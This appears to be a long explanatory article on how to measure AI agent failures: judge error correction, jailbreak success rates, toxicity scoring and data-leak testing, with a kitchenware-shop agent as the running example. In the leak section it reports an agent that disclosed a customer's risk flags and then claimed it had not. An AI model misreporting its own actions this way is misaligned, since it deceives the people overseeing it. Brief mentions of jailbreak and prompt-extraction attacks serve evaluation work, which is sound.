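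| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

System B appears 14 points more vulnerable, although the two systems are equally safe. Publishing the judge's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it is 80% in both cases.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. Missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Below that point the judge overstates the rate, and above it the judge understates it. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an automated judge with a false positive rate of 2.3% that missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. Its errors cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. If half of all attacks succeeded, this judge would report about 39%.

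### Rare failures

Failures in ordinary use are usually far below the break-even point. Suppose 0.1% of the shop agent's replies are real failures, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 replies:

| | Replies | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless replies | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about one flagged reply in twelve is a real failure. The measured rate is also nearly useless for spotting changes. If real failures doubled, the measured rate would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. A rise in the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would have about the same effect.

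Pinterest faces this problem every day because it uses a language model to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missing a tenth of violations, by comparison, can lower the measured rate by at most a tenth. They therefore tune the judge mainly to avoid false positives, and they don't trust a sudden rise until someone has checked the content behind it.

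### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula above for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced in a 1978 paper and also used to correct the results of medical screening tests. For systems A and B, it gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), which are both 50%. It works only if the judge flags real failures more often than harmless replies.

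In practice, testers have to estimate TPR and FPR from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [ *M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *T*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *M* is the measured rate, *T* the corrected rate and *n* the number of replies that only the judge has scored. The human-labelled set contains *m*₀ harmless replies and *m*₁ failures. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. All three terms are divided by (TPR − FPR)², so the uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse.

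Suppose the shop runs 2,000 separate attacks and the judge flags 30% of the replies. On a human-labelled set, the judge caught 90 of 100 failures and flagged 10 of 100 harmless replies. The corrected rate is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 31%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give an interval of about 22% to 28%. Running more attacks would hardly help, because the margin of error would still be nearly six points even with an unlimited number of them.

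More human labels would help, especially for harmless replies, which in this example contribute nine times as much to the variance as the failures do. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to decide how many more of each kind to label.

The correction is imprecise when failures are rare. Suppose the shop had estimated the 1% false positive rate in the earlier example from 10 errors in 1,000 harmless replies. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from below zero to 0.6%. To estimate the true 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the shop would need human labels for about 190,000 harmless replies. It could get the same precision without the judge by having people label about 15,000 random replies. With failures this rare, the judge is more useful for finding suspicious replies for people to read than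 for estimating the failure rate.

In practice, the correction sometimes gives impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, had only three human labels of one kind for one catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem. In the human-labelled sample, its judges missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses, yet they flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. The correction would give a violation rate of about −42%. The sample's error rates evidently don't apply to the full set of responses, perhaps because the sample contained harder cases.

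*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. With recall that low, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the false positive rate. If the judge flagged nothing, there would be no signal to correct, and the reported rate of zero would set no upper limit on the true rate.

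### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Prediction-powered inference is a method that uses human labels more directly. The tester draws a small random sample from the replies under study, has people label it, and measures how far the judge's rate is off. The tester then subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the large sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate) on the small sample.

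For example, the judge flags 14% of 10,000 replies. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 65 (13%), while people find 50 failures (10%). The judge is three points too high in that sample, so the corrected rate is 14 − 3 = 11%. If 45 of its 65 flags are real failures and 20 are false alarms, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for the 500 human labels alone. The margin is smaller because the judge is usually right, so its errors vary less from sample to sample than the failures do. If failures are very rare and the judge produces many false alarms, this simple correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they add little information.

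Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled replies and the replies under study, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference suits the shop better because the shop can draw its labelled sample at random from the replies it wants to measure. A team that must reuse labels from an earlier test can use Rogan–Gladen, but it has to show that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

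### Picking the worst of many replies

In an at-least-one rate, false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Replacing *p* with the judge's false positive rate (FPR) gives the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of *K* harmless replies, 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ, again assuming independence.

| False positive rate per reply | 1 reply | 50 replies | 392 replies | 10,000 replies |
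|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |

A judge that is excellent on single replies can therefore be useless for scoring a long search. In practice, errors are not fully independent, since a judge may repeatedly misclassify replies to one request and never misclassify replies to another, but the problem remains.

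*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes an attack called Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and concludes that false positives account for more of its success rate than they do for other attacks. Across all the attacks in the study, human labellers read 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these replies, did only slightly better than chance on average. They would do better in a normal test, because this selection left out every reply that the first judge had rated safe, including the obvious refusals.

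An attack can also use the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next. The search may then find replies that don't help an attacker but that the judge counts as jailbreaks. Using a different judge for the final score reduces this risk if the two judges make different mistakes.

People can check most of an at-least-one rate with little work. The shop has 20 goals, and for each one its employees can read the flagged replies until they find a real success or run out. This removes the false positives but doesn't find successes that the judge missed.

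### Why each system and attack needs its own check

Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe pattern in Claude 2.1's behaviour as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Errors also depend on the attack, since adding strings of nonsense to a request may produce rambling replies that look harmful to a judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

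The judge's error rate also varies by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of all attacks succeeded in both fields, an agent's measured jailbreak rate would be roughly ten percentage points lower in biology than in cybersecurity. The human labellers in that study were experienced in attacking models but were not subject experts, so some of their labels may also be wrong.

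Correcting one system's score with the judge's error rates on another system can make a comparison worse. If testers apply system A's rates to system B in the example above, they get (60 − 16) / (76 − 16), or about 73%, and the apparent gap between two equally safe systems grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology exam questions, where a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

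The shop should therefore have reviewers label a random sample of replies for each version of its agent and each type of attack, and do so again when it changes the judge's underlying model or rubric. Reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict either, because seeing it biases their labels towards it, as *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges of its own labelling form.

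## How is toxic output measured?

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has given short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1 since 2017, and researchers later built their toxicity tests around it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models. The service closes at the end of 2026, but many published toxicity rates still depend on its scores.

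### The RealToxicityPrompts measures

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Language models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scored them. The models were built to complete text, so the test resembles autocomplete more than a conversation with a support agent.

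Two measures from this test became widely used. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more, so it is an at-least-one rate with *K* = 25.

Suppose the kitchenware shop sends its agent three test messages and collects five replies to each.

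| Customer's message | Scores of the five replies | Highest | Average | Replies at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "My bowl arrived cracked" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| "You people are useless" | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 3 |

The same 15 scores give four different results:

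| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 | 0.57 |
| Toxicity probability | 2 of 3 messages | 67% |
| Average toxicity | 4.40 / 15 | 0.29 |
| Toxic fraction | 4 of 15 replies | 27% |

The toxic fraction comes closest to what customers would experience, because a customer gets one reply rather than the worst of five. Average toxicity would be the same if every reply scored 0.29, even though none of the replies would be toxic.

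The first two measures also rise with the number of texts generated. When Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

Toxicity probability measures how often at least one of several continuations of a prompt is toxic, so it doesn't show how often a single continuation is. GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 50% on non-toxic prompts, but this doesn't mean that half its output was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce the 50% figure.

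### From text to score

Perspective is a classifier trained on labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The labelling instructions were looser because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, they let labellers mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone.

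The score is meant to express how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

Researchers disagree about whether the score can be used as a probability. Gehman and colleagues treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that half the texts in Jigsaw's calibration set were toxic, which is not true of any real collection of messages. This matters a lot for an agent that is rarely toxic. On the balanced set, a score of 0.9 means nine toxic texts for every harmless one. If only 1% of the shop's messages are toxic, harmless messages are 99 times as common as toxic ones, and the ratio becomes 9 to 99. A message that scores 0.9 would then have about an 8% chance of being toxic, assuming the shop's messages otherwise resemble the calibration texts.

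The rates also depend on the threshold. If the shop counts only replies that score above 0.7, its toxic fraction falls from four replies in 15 to two in 15, and its toxicity probability falls from two messages in three to one in three, even though the agent hasn't changed. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so the shop should choose it using its own labelled messages and publish it with the result. Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies picked a threshold ad hoc and didn't report it.

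### What distorts the score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and gave users no way to stay on an old version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. Under the original scores, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic, but only 11,676 did under the new ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public suite of benchmarks. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar scores that a small change in the judge reordered them. The scores of recently added models didn't change, because HELM had scored them with a recent version of the judge, so the old ranking partly reflected when each model joined. Pozzobon and colleagues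 recommend rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model joins a benchmark, and rescoring everything if the control set's results have changed.

Classifiers also give higher toxicity scores to some people's ordinary speech. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. An agent that adapts its style to its customers could therefore appear more toxic simply because of their dialect.

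In other languages, classifiers can instead underrate toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A low toxicity rate in Hindi might therefore mean only that the classifier fails to detect Hindi insults. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five newer open systems could tell harmful texts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

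Quotation also causes false alarms. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on replies that rebut hateful statements, often by repeating them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% (±7.5 points) of these replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements themselves. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements.

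Quotations inflate an overall toxicity rate more when they are common. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that deleting quoted passages and replacing slurs barely changed the average toxicity of the counterspeech it studied. This suggests that the inflation is small in ordinary online discussion, but it may be larger for an agent that summarises complaints and translates reviews, because such an agent often repeats other people's words.

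Perspective also scores a text without the conversation around it, so a remark gets the same score whether it is made to a friend or a stranger. It scores only the first 501 characters, and Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. If an e-mail from the shop's agent turned abusive in the third paragraph, Perspective would score only the polite opening.

### After Perspective

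Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts or check published results. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help with historical comparisons but can't be used to score a new agent's output.

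No single tool has replaced it. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the model behind its name can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so operators can define toxicity themselves. Anyone can download these models and keep using the same version. The policy text also needs a version number, because editing even one sentence can change the measured rate.

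Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and calibrated open classifiers otherwise. They also warn against using the same tool to filter text and to evaluate the result. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models, so the grading couldn't catch Perspective's own mistakes. The shop could repeat this error. If a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.7 and the monthly report uses the same classifier and threshold, the reported toxicity rate will be zero even if customers receive toxic messages.

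### Policy categories

Large developers now tend to publish separate scores for different kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has nine categories, including hate, harassment, extremism and violence. A language model grades the responses in each category against the relevant policy, and the score is the share that don't break it. On deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, 0.846 for violence and 0.868 for hate.

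GPT-5.5's hate score was 0.868, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so the apparent failure rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. Requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies permit, caused the drop in score. OpenAI explained this in a footnote but left 0.868 in the table and didn't give a corrected score. Readers therefore can't tell how misleading the figure is, or whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than GPT-5.4 on the remaining prompts.

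The case shows that a judge with a written policy can still confuse repeating hateful text with expressing hate. It also shows an advantage of scoring categories separately. The drop in the hate score would have changed an equally weighted average of all nine categories by less than one percentage point, and OpenAI might never have looked into it.

Category names can also mislead. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged hate and harassment into one evaluation because they overlapped, and renamed the violence category "gore" without changing the test. The test's policy covers graphic or gratuitous gore but not violent role-play or help with violent acts, so the earlier violence score did not measure threats. By September, OpenAI was warning in its card for GPT-6 Astra that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies,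 graders and test data change.

### What should count for an agent?

Unlike a chatbot that only writes replies, the shop's agent also sends e-mails, answers reviews in public and writes summaries for employees. Any of these can be abusive, so a toxicity measure has to cover them too. OpenAI similarly extended its safety score for GPT-6 Astra to cover the model's actions as well as its responses.

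For the shop, a sensible denominator is the number of texts that the agent sends to a person or publishes. The numerator excludes abuse that the agent reads but doesn't repeat. The shop should still record how much abuse comes in, because an agent may be ruder to rude customers, and a bad week of complaints could raise its toxicity rate. It should count drafts blocked by a filter separately, because they show how the model behaves even though nobody received them.

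Quoted and translated text is harder to classify, because whether it is harmful depends on who asked for it and who reads it. The shop's policy could forbid the agent to insult, threaten or demean anyone in its own words, or to pass on abuse to the person it targets, but allow employees to ask for accurate quotations and translations. The table compares verdicts under this policy with those under a general definition based only on whether the text itself is rude or disrespectful.

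| What the agent does | General definition | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer that only an idiot breaks three bowls | toxic | toxic |
| Translates a review for an employee: "The owners are idiots" | toxic | allowed |
| Writes to the courier, at an employee's request, that its drivers are "pathetic" | toxic | toxic |
| Agrees with a cheerful customer that it's "a damn good pan" | toxic, if swearing counts as rude | allowed |
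| Tells a customer who has mentioned her weight that a smaller casserole "might do you good" | not toxic | toxic |
| Sends a customer her order record, with an employee's note calling her "a nightmare" | toxic | toxic |
| Reads an abusive e-mail and replies politely with a refund | not toxic | allowed |

Five of the seven outputs are toxic under the general definition, and four are toxic under the shop's policy. The two definitions give different results for three of the seven, so switching from one to the other might barely change the shop's toxicity rate but considerably change its list of messages to fix.

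The casserole remark needs the most context. A judge can recognise it as demeaning only by reading the customer's earlier message, so the shop has to give its judge the whole conversation. The shop also has to specify who receives each text, or the judge can't distinguish the translated review from the order record.

### One scale or a policy for each deployment?

The main argument for a universal scale is that it allows comparison. HELM could rank 37 models because one judge scored them all by the same definition. If every operator writes its own policy, a rate of 0.1% for one agent and 0.3% for another is little evidence of which is more toxic, and an operator can lower its rate by narrowing its policy. Hartmann and colleagues, who are critical of the single scale, acknowledge that classifiers with editable policies leave the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt.

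One argument against a universal toxicity score is that people disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that ratings vary with the rater's personal experience of harassment, membership of an often-targeted group, and attitudes to filtering online discussion. A 2022 study described by Sabadin and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. A universal score usually averages such differences, and its users rarely learn whose opinions went into it. Hartmann and colleagues propose replacing the universal score with several instruments, each for a specific kind of content, under shared governance.

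However, splitting toxicity into categories can create new disagreements. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* also found that people who agree a comment is toxic still disagree about which category it belongs to, such as threat or insult. A broad score can therefore be more reliable than narrow ones. Merging hate and harassment, as OpenAI did, is a practical response to this overlap.

A universal definition of toxicity could be based on what a message does, such as threatening or isolating someone, rather than on a list of bad words. Sabadin and colleagues hypothesise that these acts are more alike across languages than the vocabulary used to perform them. If they are right, a judge that recognised these acts could apply one standard in many places. The datasets needed to test this don't exist yet.

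To choose between models, the shop needs a public test with a fixed judge and threshold, run on all of them at the same time. It needs its own policy to find out whether its agent abuses people, because no general scale includes a rule about employees' notes. Publishing that policy next to the rate makes it harder to lower the rate by quietly redefining abuse.

Either way, the result depends on how the shop combines its raters' labels. Suppose five people label 400 of the agent's messages. All five call 4 messages toxic, three or four people call another 6 toxic, and one or two call a further 20 toxic. The toxicity rate is 1% if the shop requires unanimity, 2.5% by majority vote and 7.5% if one vote is enough. The 20 messages that only a minority found toxic account for most of that range, and the shop should read them before deciding what its policy forbids.

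## How are policy leaks measured?

A shop's courier needs a customer's address, but other customers must not have it, so whether a message containing the address is a leak depends on who receives it. To measure leaks, the shop therefore needs a list of confidential items and, for each item, the people and systems that may receive it.

### What escapes, and how

| What escapes | Example at the shop | A route it might take |
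|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | the rule that only late deliveries earn a voucher | a reply to a customer |
| Credentials | the password to the shop's e-mail account | a file shared with a supplier |
| Personal data | a customer's address | an e-mail to the wrong customer |
| Business records | the price the shop pays for its pans | a tool call, such as a search on an outside website |

Any of these items can leak through any of the routes, but many tests check only the agent's final answer. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, distinguish seven routes: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. They ran 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models. A typical task included 29 sensitive fields, but the agent needed only three. When two agents shared the work, 27.2% of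 runs exposed a protected field in the final answer and 68.8% exposed one in the messages between the agents. In 41.7% of runs, a protected field leaked through an internal route but not through the answer, so a test of answers alone would have missed the leak. In a smaller sample, agents sent protected data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model.

The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The 68.8% also depends on a strict definition. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever one agent passes another a field that the task doesn't require, even if the same operator runs both agents and no outsider sees the message. They argue that an intruder could later steal any extra copy, and that privacy law limits internal sharing too. An operator could reasonably call this exposure and keep the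 word "leak" for data that reaches someone with no right to it, as long as it reports the two separately. Leaks through tool calls are less debatable. If the shop's agent pastes a customer's whole record into an outside address checker, the data has left the shop even though no reply mentions it.

### Searching for the secret

Suppose a customer's record contains the note "Customer away 3 to 17 March, leave parcels with number 12". In February a stranger asks the agent when to drop something off. The agent replies, "Nobody will be home for the first half of next month, but the neighbours can take it in." The agent has revealed when the house will be empty without using any words from the note.

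An exact-match search checks everything the agent sends for the protected string. It works well for a long random password, but misses the password if the agent writes it with spaces between the characters. Short strings cause false alarms, because a house number or a surname like Baker often appears in harmless text.

Text overlap also detects incomplete copies. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) defines two scores from it:

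recall = length of the shared sequence ÷ number of words in the secret

precision = length of the shared sequence ÷ number of words in the output

*PSM* (2025), which measures how easily attackers extract hidden instructions, counts an extraction as successful if recall exceeds 0.9. *Breaking Agent Backbones* uses the lower of recall and precision, which suits a test that examines one specific part of the output. This score would miss a 20-word secret copied in full into a 200-word e-mail if it were applied to the whole e-mail, because precision would be only 10%.

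Overlap also doesn't measure meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the coming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse each step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a faithful rewording scores 27. The reversed version keeps about 95% of the original words in order, so it would pass the threshold in *PSM*, whereas the reply about the empty house has a recall of zero.

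Testers can also plant a marker, a unique string placed among the confidential data, and search the agent's output for it. Since the string exists nowhere else, finding it in the output proves a leak. But an agent that summarises the text around the marker usually leaves the marker out, so the test misses the leak. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) also points out that markers tied to a document's formatting usually disappear when someone copies the document as plain text, which is how text often reaches a language model.

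Fake credentials are markers that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. If a thief picks at random from *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection as

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the alarm fails. With two real passwords, eight fake ones and a perfect alarm, the shop would catch the thief 80% of the time. A thief who can tell which passwords are real will avoid the fakes, and the chance falls towards zero.

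Pattern matching searches for text in the format of a card number, e-mail address or similar identifier, so it can find personal data that nobody listed in advance, but not data without a fixed format, such as travel plans. It also flags look-alikes, such as the ticket number "TIC-987-65-4321", whose digits are laid out like a US social security number. At the shop, it would flag every order confirmation that repeats a customer's own address to her.

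El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 labelled extracts, about half of which contained a leak.

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless extracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The 8% depends partly on how many of the secrets carried a marker, so it isn't a general figure. Most of the leaks that the two cheaper methods missed were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. In ordinary traffic, most of the judge's flags would be wrong because leaks are much rarer.

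### Asking who may know

A language-model judge can check the recipient as well as the text. It receives the protected items, the rules about who may have them and a record of what the agent did, then decides whether anyone received something they shouldn't have. The sentence about the empty house is a leak if it goes to a stranger, but may be fine if it goes to the neighbour at number 12. Researchers call this standard contextual integrity, meaning that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it.

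Such judges do well when the rules are explicit. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 157 protected items and on 92% of the 50 tasks they came from. The paper attributes much of this agreement to clear written privacy rules and to having the judge cite the leaked text. *Capable but Careless* (2026) combines a text matcher with a judge to score agents that operate computers. The combined verdicts had a kappa of 0.89 with human labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Switching to another judge model changed the verdict in only 0.2% of scenarios, although two models can make the same mistakes.

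Judges can only apply rules that have been written down. If a shop's policy doesn't say whether a husband may ask about his wife's order, two judges can disagree about whether answering him is a leak without either being wrong.

### The Singapore–Korea test

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in which agents did ordinary work without being attacked. The twelve scenarios included writing welcome e-mails to new employees, processing refunds and moving settings from a private code repository to a public one. In each case the agent came across information it should not pass on.

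The institutes shared the scenarios but independently built their own environments, tools and simulated users. Each ran three unnamed models ten times per scenario, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model judged every run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, with separate criteria for correctness (whether the agent did the task) and safety (whether it handled the data properly). The criteria were as factual as possible, so the judge checked, for example, whether any e-mail disclosed an API key, a type of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". People reviewed about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

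Agents met every correctness and safety criterion in 15% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, scenario set and environment. In every combination of the three, they met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria, so a typical failed run contained one or two mistakes.

In one scenario, which closely resembles the kitchenware shop, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands to know who supplies it and at what price. In every run in Singapore's environment, two of the three models did the task correctly but broke at least one safety criterion. The third, Model B, met all the safety criteria. A test that measured only whether the customer got a delivery update would have ranked Model B slightly below the other two.

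Some results differed greatly between environments. On the six scenarios that Singapore had developed, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore but only 35% in Korea. The gap came from correctness, because Model B was fully safe in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in Korea.

### Why "not applicable" matters

An agent can't leak anything in an e-mail it never sends, so Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent hadn't reached the step where the leak could happen. They left these cases out of the safety rate and reported how many there were. The table gives Korea's results on the six scenarios it had developed. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what the results would be without the label.

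| Model | Passed | Failed | Not applicable | Safety rate | Rate if "not applicable" counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 54 | 16 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| B | 292 | 28 | 30 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| C | 227 | 56 | 67 | 80.2% | 84.0% |

Without the label, Models A and C would look almost equally safe, even though 19% of the safety checks on Model C tested nothing, compared with about 5% for Model A. Even 80.2% may overstate Model C's safety, because the steps it failed to reach may have been the harder ones.

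The label can be hard to apply. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge called this an "effective protective measure" and marked the agent as safe. The human reviewer chose "not applicable", since the agent had never seen the secrets. The reviewer's label is better for predicting what the agent will do once it opens the files.

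Agents' own reports are unreliable for counting leaks. In a refund scenario, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to that customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI measured data exfiltration, the disclosure of data to places where it shouldn't go, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked in realistic office software, including e-mail, messaging and sales tools. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but the agents could complete every task safely. It ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval.

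| Data exfiltration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than a third but made no clear difference to GPT-6 Astra's, which rose by 0.2 points, too little to interpret. Astra, the newer model, has less than a third of Sol's rate without the policy and about half with it. The rates with the policy are more relevant to users, who get it by default.

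Asking for confirmation seems to prevent leaks less well than it prevents unwanted purchases. It cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%, a much larger reduction than for leaks. With the policy on, data exfiltration was the most common of the seven kinds of harm for both models. Perhaps an agent can more easily recognise that it is about to spend money than that an attachment contains private information.

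Like the other hard tests, this one doesn't estimate how often either model leaks data in ordinary use.

### What counts as one leak?

Suppose the shop has a bad month with four kinds of leak.

| What happened | Incidents | People affected | Items disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-mail included the names, addresses and phone numbers of 4,000 customers | 1 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Thirty replies each contained another customer's address | 30 | 30 | 30 |
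| One customer received another's history of 40 orders | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| A shared file contained the password to the shop's e-mail account | 1 | 0 so far | 1 |

The misplaced addresses make up 91% of the incidents but less than 1% of the people affected. The number of incidents measures how often the agent makes mistakes, so it's the best count for finding and fixing faults. The number of people affected is a closer measure of harm. Neither count reflects the seriousness of the password leak, which could give a thief access to every customer's correspondence.

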